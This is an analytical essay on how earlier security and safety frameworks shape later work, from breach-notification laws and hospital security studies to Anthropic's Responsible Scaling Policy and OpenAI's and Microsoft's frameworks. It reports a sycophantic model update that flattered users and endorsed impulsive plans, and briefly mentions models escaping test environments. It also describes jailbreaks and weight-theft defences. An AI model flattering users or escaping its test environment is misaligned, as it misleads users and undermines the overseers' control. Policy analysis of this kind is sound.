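If a thief steals a laptop holding readable records of 6,000 New Yorkers, the firm has to write to all 6,000 people and notify three state agencies and the main credit reporting companies. It doesn't have to tell anyone if the laptop is encrypted. A security officer can't prevent every loss or theft, but can encrypt the firm's laptops so that it doesn't have to disclose one.

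Encryption was also cheap. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014), a study of hospitals, estimated what common security products cost per user over three years. Encryption cost $24, and intrusion detection, which monitors a network for signs of an attacker, cost $354.50. At those prices, encrypting 40,000 laptops would cost just under $1 million. Intrusion detection for the same number of users would cost about $14 million and would not exempt the firm from sending breach notification letters.

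The exemption also gave managers something they could count, like the test scores in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of the teacher. An executive with no technical training can ask what share of laptops the firm has encrypted and expect a number, but can't easily judge whether the network would withstand a skilled intruder.

Properly encrypted data is useless to a thief, so firms that encrypted in response to the exemption protected their customers from one kind of loss. But disk encryption does little against an attacker who is already inside the network. In 2008, malware at the payment processor Heartland extracted the details of about 130 million cards from transactions passing through its systems. The statutes were also vague about what counted as encryption. Thaw points out that a file locked with the built-in encryption of Microsoft Office 2003 would probably have qualified, although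 attackers could easily break it.

An exemption can reward a wider range of security work. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software UnStandards*, describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields a business from liability for data breaches if it has suitable controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A firm seeking that protection has to consider its security as a whole. Thaw (2015), in *Data Breach (Regulatory) Effects*, similarly recommends that lawmakers make any breach disclosure rule part of a broader security framework.

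### What the security officers described

The nine interviews took place in 2008 and 2009 and lasted about two hours each. Five of the officers worked in or close to health care: at a care provider, a health insurer, a drug company, a supplier of health information technology and a university with a large medical campus. Only one came from financial services. Five of the nine officers said breach laws played a substantial part in their security work, though the interviewers did not ask about these laws specifically.

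The stated main aim of Burstein, Mulligan and Thaw's *Chief Security Officer Study* was to understand how the legal system influences large organisations' security investment. The officers probably knew that the researchers were interested in law, so their talking about legal duties is unsurprising, but they could have talked about many other legal duties.

One officer at a large health care organisation said the laws had led it to encrypt 40,000 laptops very quickly. An officer at a telecoms company said all its computers now had to be encrypted. Some officers welcomed this because a clear target made compliance simpler and left them free to choose the product.

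A health care officer was less happy with breach notification laws. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the officer's team could not afford to buy tools and skills against what the officer called the "cyber apocalypse", so it planned to develop its own. The laws then "reversed the whole direction security was taking". The organisation moved money to encryption and gave little thought to whether anyone used the data it was encrypting.

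This is the most direct account of crowding out in Thaw's study, and it describes work on a common, smaller danger displacing work on a rare, severe one. But it is one person's recollection, and Thaw gives no budgets or staff numbers. The organisation may have spent more on security overall, and nobody can say whether its original plan would have worked.

This case is evidence against the idea that the first framework persists. HIPAA already required health organisations to plan for their own risks, and this one had apparently been doing so, but a later and more specific law changed its priorities within about three years. The kind of rule seems to have mattered more in this case than when it came in the sequence.

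Thaw concluded that breach laws also made firms less dependent on their security professionals' judgement. HIPAA and GLBA require "reasonable" security, and general managers rarely know what that means for a computer network, so they have to rely on technical staff. Bamberger and Mulligan similarly found that vague privacy duties made firms develop their own expertise. But under the breach laws' encryption exemption, managers could set the goal and check the result themselves.

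Vague rules also made it hard for officers to justify requests for money, because nobody could say how much security was reasonable. The FTC's cases gave them little help, since many involved failures so obvious that a firm with mediocre security could still look good by comparison. A specific rule can support a budget request better than a broad one.

### Voluntary and mandated security in hospitals

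Much of the numerical evidence on whether legal pressure makes security work less effective comes from hospitals. Kwon and Johnson distinguished proactive investments, made before a hospital has suffered a breach, from reactive ones, made after. They used a hazard model, which estimates how different factors change the chance of a failure at any given moment. Johnson reports in *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* that the study followed 2,386 American hospitals over five years and found lower failure rates with proactive investment.

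Proactive investment seemed to help less under a legal mandate. In a version of the analysis based on estimated spending, each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4% lower risk of failure without a mandate, but only about a 1% lower risk with one (0.960 × 1.032 = 0.991). This may be because a hospital investing voluntarily studies its particular threats, while one under a mandate buys whatever satisfies the law.

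But the same analysis links the mandate itself to a much lower risk, about 79% lower for a hospital with no security investment of either kind. The law may have already made hospitals do the most useful things, leaving less for further spending to achieve. Diminishing returns would then explain the result, even if mandates don't lead to poor choices. The estimate for the weaker benefit is also less than twice its standard error, so the true effect could easily be smaller or absent.

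An earlier study of 243 hospitals, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), found that in organisations with mature security operations, compliance had no effect on actual security, but breaches did hurt compliance. The study measured compliance by each hospital's own perception, so it is weak evidence about the value of the rules.

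Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, tried to measure the symbolic compliance that Edelman described in employment law. They combined data on more than 5,000 hospitals with records of 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013, and counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital used. Across all hospitals, those with more technologies had more breaches. The pattern was much the same when they compared one year's technologies with another year's breaches, which makes it less likely that it arose simply because hospitals bought products after an attack.

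Angst and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. In one group, more security technology was associated with a growing risk. In the other, the trend was not clearly different from flat. The researchers called the first group symbolic adopters, who install technology without making it part of daily work, and the second group substantive adopters.

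Nobody observed whether the first group's adoption was symbolic. The model identified hospitals with worsening breach records, and the label "symbolic" came from theory. Some of the group's characteristics fit that theory. These hospitals were more often small, for-profit and members of small health systems, all of which might limit the effort they put into security. They were also more often old, as we would expect if long-established routines are hard to adapt to new demands. But we can't tell from a hospital's age which safety duty it took on first.

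The symbolic group can also hardly have contained more than a few hundred hospitals. By 2013 its estimated chance of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's, but only 121 of 5,882 hospitals had a breach that year. The researchers also counted a breach at a parent company against every hospital it owned, so a few large incidents could have strongly influenced the results.

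### What full compliance leaves uncovered

A firm can follow a security standard completely and still be easy to attack. For *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), six researchers examined three American standards, for federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid. They went line by line, looking for problems that would remain even with perfect compliance, and found 148, including vague instructions, outdated technology and rules that nobody could enforce as written.

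Four experts who had worked with these standards assessed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere and rejected 3. The researchers had favoured the most serious problems when choosing the 49, so the same proportions may not hold for the rest. All four had seen auditors use the standards as checklists, so it is realistic to read the standards literally.

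Compliance also takes a lot of labour. One participating organisation had assigned 10% of its workforce to it. Some firms do the required work just before an audit and neglect it until the next one. Auditors certified the retailer Target under the payment card standard in September 2013, and two months later it suffered a massive data breach.

The study shows that a firm can't take a good audit as proof that it has dealt with the dangers outside the audit's scope. It does not show that these organisations would have been safer without the standards. Stevens and colleagues regard the standards as potentially valuable, and committing 10% of staff to them could be worthwhile if the alternative was to do nothing. The study also does not compare different orders of adoption.

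Many security teams seem to know that compliance alone does not make them secure. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) asked 40 security professionals in essential services what their organisations did beyond their legal and contractual duties. Only 10 thought compliance was enough to establish basic security, and 37 said their organisations had added measures of their own. Common additions included multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, and searches for attackers who might already be inside the network.

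Such additions would be rare if compliance routinely used up all the available effort, so the survey is evidence against the strongest version of crowding out. But the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, and people who volunteer for a survey about extra security may work at unusually careful organisations. An organisation can also add several measures and still do less than it would have done without the audits. The health care officer's team, for example, might have answered "yes" to this survey after giving up most of its original plan.

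### Did breach laws reduce breaches?

Thaw's argument depends on breach laws having caused the fall in reports after 2008. Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working… But They Could*, presents research that casts doubt on this. Because states passed their laws in different years, he and Brad Greenwood could compare the change in breaches after a state passed its law with the change over the same years in states that had not yet passed one. Their comparison covered all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 2005 to 2019.

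They found no effect of the laws on the number of breaches or records lost. Giving residents the right to sue made no difference, and the result was similar for outside attacks and employees' mistakes. From 2005 to 2010, the laws were associated with about 5% less identity theft, which agrees with earlier research. Over the full period, the association was smaller and indistinguishable from zero.

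The estimates are fairly imprecise, though Vaaler describes them as precise findings of no effect. The best estimate for the number of breaches is a 3% fall, but the data are compatible with anything from a 23% fall to a 21% rise. The range for lost records is much wider, from a fall of about two-thirds to a fivefold increase.

A comparison between states may also miss much of the laws' effect. A breach law protects a state's residents wherever the firm is based, so a national retailer had to comply with California's law from 2003 even if its home state had none. If it responded by encrypting all its laptops nationwide, breaches would have fallen in all states at once, and the drop would have looked like part of the national trend. Vaaler and Greenwood also found no effect among smaller firms that operate locally, which partly answers this objection. The laws may also have prevented some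 breaches while bringing others to light, so that the reported total hardly changed.

The interviews and the state comparison are compatible. A law can lead firms to encrypt tens of thousands of laptops without visibly changing the total, especially if attackers are improving at the same time. But without good evidence that the laws reduced breaches, it is hard to treat the two slopes after 2008 as a measure of how well each group responded to the laws.

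### Officers who gained from new rules

New reporting duties have also strengthened security officers. TRUST's *CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007) describes a study published that year by a law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, based on a literature review and interviews with several security chiefs. According to a passage quoted in Schneier's *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (2007), breach duties "empowered" these officers to introduce access controls, auditing and encryption. The laws also made departments cooperate, since a firm has to monitor who uses its data before it can detect a breach.

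An enforcement case against another firm can help in the same way. One officer Thaw interviewed, at a large information technology company, used the FTC's action against the retailer TJX to defend security practices that colleagues might otherwise have resisted.

A more recent example is the rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, introduced in September 2023. It requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and to describe each year how the board oversees cybersecurity risks. CSIS's *Are Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Working?* draws on interviews with more than a dozen security officers, lawyers, officials and other specialists. One security officer had used the rule to obtain a bigger budget, higher pay and liability insurance, and now met the board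 more often. Lawyers said more boards were spending hours rehearsing their response to an attack.

Another officer's team had spent much of its time answering auditors' questions about even the smallest security notices, although the company had no significant incident that year. Everyone interviewed agreed that the rule had improved compliance processes and drawn boards' attention to security. CSIS found no evidence yet that the rule had increased investment in security itself.

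These cases suggest that the officer's position affects whether a new duty helps or hinders other work. An officer who can take the rule to the board may get money for several purposes, while one who only receives the auditors' questions loses time. A dozen interviews can't show which is more common. All of these firms had some security function before the SEC acted, so whether security came first doesn't explain the difference between the two officers.

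### What carries over to AI

The encryption exemption is the part of this history most relevant to AI developers. Anthropic, for example, counts protecting its model weights from theft among its security priorities. If a law required developers to report such a theft unless the weights were encrypted, they would quickly encrypt their stored copies. But a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controlled that computer might still be able to copy them. A developer could satisfy the exemption and remain exposed to the most capable attackers. An exemption like Ohio's, which is tied to a broad security programme, would give security staff more reason to work on that problem.

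In health care, long experience with security has not yet led to comparable work on AI risks. HIPAA Journal reports on a study that found health care organisations covered 83% of recommended practice in cybersecurity oversight and governance, but on average only 31% of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Timing must explain some of this gap, because the AI framework dates from 2023 and these organisations have worked on security for two decades.

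The statistical methods are harder to apply to AI developers. Thaw could compare trends because organisations reported more than 2,000 breaches in eleven years. Catastrophes caused by AI are too rare to show a monthly trend, and a developer that has had none may have been careful or lucky. Researchers would have to compare something more frequent, such as the faults that outside testers find in each developer's safeguards.

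The health care officer's account is more troubling for developers that started with catastrophic risk. A later law that rewards a single, easily checked measure could draw them away from the work they were founded to do.

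## AI developers that began with catastrophic risk

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, two years before California's governor signed SB 53. Privacy law already applied to the company, but the RSP is the best candidate for its first framework because it introduced a dedicated officer, a set of tests and rules about launches. The policy's history is also unusually easy to follow from outside, because Anthropic has published each version with reasons for the changes and the man who led the largest rewrite has described at length what he thinks went wrong.

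### How the policy worked

The 2023 policy made conditional promises (Anthropic, 2026). If a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

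According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer as well. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release a model, reviews major contracts, monitors whether the work has enough resources and receives reports of noncompliance.

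Later versions of Anthropic's policy spelled out the procedure. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first check whether a model is notably more capable than the last one they examined in full. If it is, or if six months of improvements have built up, they have to show that the model is unlikely to reach any of the policy's capability thresholds. If they can't, the company treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold. It then upgrades the safeguards, tests them, and checks that the model doesn't need the next level of safeguards.

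A model reached the lowest weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Crossing this threshold triggered the ASL-3 standards, which protect against misuse and against theft of the model's weights by non-state attackers. A higher threshold covered help to state weapons programmes. Two other thresholds covered AI that automates AI research, and the higher of these required at least ASL-4 security, which protects against theft by states.

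In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the weapons risk was low. He adds that more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy that became version 3.0. He speaks for himself, not the company, and is defending a change he had wanted for a year.

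### What the policy made the company do

Karnofsky's best example of success is resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic built classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Its researchers prioritized them largely because the RSP put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks.

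Building a good classifier was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit it into the systems that serve customers and keep it cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests it had blocked, and decided who deserved an exemption. Companies that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to run the same filters. The people involved had different managers, priorities and opinions about what was dangerous, so the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with many departments to coordinate them. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, only some teams would have made the effort, leaving the models easy to jailbreak.

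BP's refining business had no such senior owner for process safety. Anthropic's experience suggests that giving a rare risk an owner and a public target can get results across a whole company, even when no regulator is checking. However, this evidence rests on one insider's judgement of what would have happened without them. Other developers have since built similar classifiers, although Anthropic credits its own example for some of that.

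How much protection the classifiers gave is also open to dispute. A commenter on Karnofsky's post estimates that jailbreaking practically any model takes about ten hours, and considers that a minor inconvenience for anyone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. The commenter says they spent only about five hours thinking about the question. Karnofsky himself is unsure the goal deserved all the energy it received.

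The effect on security was more mixed. Karnofsky believes the RSP led Anthropic to build up its security staff and capabilities more aggressively and to focus on protecting model weights. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data can leave the company's network. Because model weights are very large files, these limits make them slower to steal and give defenders more time to notice a theft.

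Staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 security should stop even a sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. If the standard excluded such insiders, Anthropic would probably have met it without the network limits. The company explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders in version 2.2, which took effect in the same month as the ASL-3 safeguards. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. The argument is sensible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just when the company needed to meet it.

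### Crowding out by a voluntary promise

Karnofsky worries that focusing on weights and network limits led Anthropic to underinvest in what he calls the "unsexy" side of security. By this he means many small improvements that would better protect the company from a wide range of attacks, most of them unrelated to model weights.

This resembles the case of the health care organisation that dropped its wider security plan to focus on encryption, except that the pressure at Anthropic came from the company's own written promise rather than a breach notification law. Most of the work took place before SB 53 took effect. Crowding out therefore doesn't require a legal penalty; a conspicuous target is enough if missing it would embarrass the company or delay a launch.

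A catastrophic-risk policy may have drawn effort away from routine security, which is the reverse of what critics of early legal duties fear. But Karnofsky says only that underinvestment may have happened, and gives no budgets or staff numbers. The policy also increased overall security capacity, so routine security could have received a smaller share and still had more resources than before.

Anthropic's testing schedule is a firmer example because the company reported its effects directly. The first version of the RSP required Anthropic to run its main evaluations every three months. The company found that this forced teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods. One round finished three days late because staff were improving how they drew out the model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) recorded the delay in its log of policy changes as a failure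 to meet the letter of the RSP. The second version, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months.

Anyone can check whether a safety test was on time, but judging whether it was thorough takes an expert. The teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example faced the same problem. The company noticed it within about a year and relaxed the deadline.

### Pressure on risk assessments

Leaving the upper levels undefined caused a different problem. Most people took ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. In a report, the research organisation RAND described the strongest level of such security as "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without slowing development drastically,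 perhaps for years. Staff could either attempt projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, but he doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

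Such pressure can affect what a company announces without anyone lying. Suppose the company loses C by declaring that a model has crossed a threshold, and that wrongly keeping quiet does harm L. If the company thinks the probability that the model has crossed is p, it should declare when pL is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. Let L be 100. If declaring only means writing an extra report, C might be 5, and the company will declare at any probability above 5%. If declaring means a long pause, C might be 60, and the company will wait until the probability exceeds 60%. Given the same evidence and a probability of 30%, the company would declare in the first case but not in the second.

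On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### What version 3.0 replaced and what it kept

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moved most of the demanding safeguards for future models into the second group and dropped the commitment to pause. The table compares version 2.2 with version 3.4, the latest revision.

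| What a model can do | Required by version 2.2 | Planned under version 3.4, whatever competitors do |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 safeguards |
| Give expert-level help to a well-funded weapons programme | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had yet to define | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers |
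| Do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security and a written case that the risk from misaligned goals was acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Speed up AI progress dramatically | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states | Ambitious security research, monitoring of internal AI development, alignment tests and public reports |

Two kinds of document have taken over much of the thresholds' role. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

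The risk taxonomy also changed. Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite added sabotage by AI systems inside important organisations, and removed nuclear and radiological weapons along with a reference to cyberattacks. The tools changed less, since the classifiers and existing security measures stayed in place. Authority hardly changed, as the Responsible Scaling Officer kept the power to approve launches and staff could still report violations anonymously. Anthropic handles its duties under the new state laws in separate documents, so the RSP still covers only catastrophic risk.

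### Evidence on lock-in

The rewrite is good evidence against a strong form of lock-in, in which a company can no longer change its framework. The company replaced the central rule of its first framework in under two and a half years, even though that rule had helped build its reputation and many firms had copied it.

Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025 and calls what followed "a very long and effortful process". He was working full-time on the policy and believed throughout that year that it was distorting the company's safety work every day, but the company kept it. He wishes the change had come much sooner. It was difficult partly because outsiders had come to treat the policy as a binding promise. If he had expected this, he would have argued for a much less ambitious first version.

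Anthropic eventually changed the policy, so this looks more like a serious delay than lock-in. The delay was also shorter than the nearly two and a half years between the first and third versions, because Anthropic spent the first part of that period learning how the policy worked in practice. The year after February 2025 is a better measure of resistance to change.

What survived the rewrite is more informative than how long it took. The classifiers, the weight security and the officer outlasted the rule that had justified them, as we would expect if first frameworks persist mainly through staff and tools. But they may have survived simply because they were useful. The case can't separate the two explanations because no comparable developer began with privacy and later adopted the same policy.

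### Promises and critics

Some critics offer a simpler explanation, that Anthropic abandoned its commitments when they became burdensome. The commenter under Karnofsky's post reports hearing from Anthropic employees on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company, and considers the change a broken promise. The commenter had repeatedly warned that protecting weights from state-backed hackers was unachievable, and says that most Anthropic employees dismissed the warning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also writes that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

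Karnofsky replies that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies, and that the version METR promoted in 2023 already described a way out if competitors rushed ahead. Anthropic's own policy contained such a clause in a footnote. Williams and Freund found that it originally covered only an "extreme emergency", and that the second version broadened it to cover any competitor about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firm commitment.

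The timing fits both accounts. Anthropic changed the rule before reaching the levels at which it would have been most burdensome, which would make sense whether it was correcting a design flaw or avoiding that burden. Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place, which counts in its favour.

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They still think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they doubt Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They value the new reports but object that the company still largely evaluates its own work.

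They also suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Roadmap. That would protect the work from being crowded out, as a legal minimum protects a privacy office.

### After the rewrite

Anthropic then revised the policy four times between April 2 and July 8, 2026, as many times as it had up to and including version 3.0. One revision gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Another narrowed guaranteed access to fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Version 3.4, from July, was still current on December 2.

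Two of the revisions dealt with the threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic has found hard to define. In version 3.4, the threshold can be met if AI capabilities progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration is likely. For example, if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold. The July revision specified that the threshold isn't met when AI tools merely keep progress from slowing.

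On November 10, Anthropic told the SEC that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

Version 2.2 would have required ASL-4 security before Anthropic could train or release a model that crossed the nearest equivalent threshold. Under version 3.4, the main consequences of meeting the threshold are plans for research and monitoring, and an outside review if a Risk Report on such a model is heavily redacted. The announcement fits Karnofsky's account of the pressure, since Anthropic declared the threshold met after the consequences had become much less restrictive. It also weakens the suspicion that the company would keep redefining the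 threshold to avoid crossing it.

Making declarations easier has not ended disagreement about the assessments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had access to a great deal of private data, but it isn't a complete outsider because it helped devise this kind of policy.

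On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No rule in the RSP required the delay. According to Rojas (2026), *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to projects that included alignment.

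Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them. In an essay quoted by Derek Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei describes this as a costly delay and adds that the company had also restricted one model's internal use. The classifiers fell short even though, only weeks earlier, Anthropic had met, ahead of schedule, a Roadmap goal for testing them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the people it pays to find them in its biological weapons classifiers.

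The delays concerned protection against misuse and protection of the weights, the same two safeguards as in the 2023 policy. This overlap is the best sign that Anthropic's first framework still shapes its decisions, even though the framework has lost its central rule. But a newer developer with equally capable models might have chosen the same priorities, especially after models from several companies escaped their test environments that summer. Amodei said no specific incident had caused the delay in training.

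Amodei also made it clear that the company was acting at its own discretion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development in general infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down enough to proceed safely. Under the old policy, employees could have pointed to a written rule if the company had resumed too soon, but now they mostly have to rely on its leaders' judgement.

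### OpenAI and the harms outside its framework

OpenAI is a less clear case of starting with catastrophic risk. It ran ChatGPT for a year with usage rules and content filters before publishing its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, so its first safety framework may have been its product rules. But it already had a team and a launch procedure for catastrophic risk when two everyday harms, sycophancy and emotional reliance, became prominent in 2025. It therefore had to decide whether to add them to the Preparedness Framework or deal with them elsewhere.

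The second version of the framework, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

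Coggins, Saeri and colleagues compared this version with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025). They found that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of those risks. They also found that it encourages the release of models with some dangerous capabilities and allows the chief executive to release models with even more dangerous ones. A framework designed for catastrophes can be expected to cover few risks, and this is a problem only if nobody with comparable authority handles the others.

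Ten days after publishing that version, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its standard tests and user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of its launch checks tested specifically for sycophancy. One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers.

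OpenAI responded by promising to change its general safety review so that behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, could block a launch. It did not make sycophancy a fourth tracked capability. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, describes a similar approach to emotional reliance, which the company added to its baseline pre-release safety tests alongside its existing tests on suicide and self-harm.

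This arrangement is closest to a parallel system, although OpenAI built it by extending an older review. It follows from the framework's criteria, because emotional reliance usually develops gradually and people can recover from it. The number affected may still be very large. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million.

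Responsibility for these harms is harder to trace than the tests for them. OpenAI set up a council of eight outside experts on well-being in October 2025, but it only advises. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a new head of preparedness that December, he mentioned both cybersecurity and the effects of models on mental health. The executive in charge of catastrophic risk might therefore take on some of this work without any change to the framework's categories.

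### Were ordinary harms less well covered?

Anthropic's RSP was never meant to cover ordinary harms. Version 2.2 left misinformation, incitement to violence, fraud and abuse to the company's Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers. Other staff at the company study the effects of its models on society. But ordinary harms were outside the RSP's system of thresholds, and its commitment to pause did not apply to them.

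Karnofsky himself asks whether strong resistance to jailbreaks on a few topics is better than moderate resistance on many. Anthropic chose the few topics because the RSP required it. If the same engineers could instead have made the model somewhat harder to misuse for fraud or harassment, the choice left protection against ordinary harms weaker than it could have been, although nobody has measured by how much.

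OpenAI's experience supports this more concretely. In April 2025 it had detailed tests for help with biological weapons, but none at launch for a fault that users noticed within days. The fault also proved fixable once someone set a target for a closely related problem. On OpenAI's test of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the updated GPT-5 model of October 2025 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the version it replaced. OpenAI designed and marked this test, so the figures probably overstate the improvement, but they suggest that the earlier gap resulted largely from the company's priorities.

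Those priorities may have had little to do with catastrophic risk. The training signal that encouraged flattery came from an effort to please users, and commercial pressure could have led a company with no Preparedness Framework to make the same mistake. Sycophancy is also harder to define than a dangerous answer about a pathogen, since the same supportive reply can be kind to one user and harmful to another. A developer that had moderated content for ten years before building a chatbot would be a useful comparison. If its staff had tested for emotional reliance earlier, the order in which OpenAI built its safety systems would look more important.

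## AI developers that began with privacy, content or product rules

Microsoft, Google, Meta and the large Chinese developers had staff and procedures for other harms before they wrote anything about catastrophic risk. Microsoft mostly extended what it had. Google and Meta set up separate frameworks alongside their older reviews, and most Chinese developers have not published a framework.

### Microsoft

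Microsoft's first framework was for security. In January 2002 Bill Gates told staff to put security ahead of new features. The company later required its software to go through the Security Development Lifecycle, a series of checks during design and coding.

Microsoft's work on AI governance began in 2017 with a research committee. The company adopted AI principles in 2018 and opened an Office of Responsible AI in 2019. Natasha Crampton, who runs the office, wrote on Microsoft's blog in 2023 that the company "took a page out of our playbooks for privacy, security, and accessibility". It mainly copied how those programmes were organised, with a senior leader for responsible AI in each core business group and a network of "champions" across the company. By 2023, nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time.

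The office's internal rules, the Responsible AI Standard, also date from 2019. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), a project gets a special review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Read literally, this covers a model that helps someone make a weapon, a risk that a privacy form would miss. But Microsoft published no thresholds for that danger until February 2025. Its most capable products had run on OpenAI's models for years, so Microsoft itself had less reason to test for weapons knowledge.

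Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) set risk thresholds for releasing its models. Staff first test a model on benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. If it performs at the frontier, they test it for three dangerous capabilities (help with weapons of mass destruction, help with cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy) and rate each one low, medium, high or critical. A model rates high on weapons if, for example, it gives someone with a science education meaningful help in making a known weapon of mass destruction. If any rating is high or critical, Microsoft has to bring that risk down to medium or low before release, or pause.

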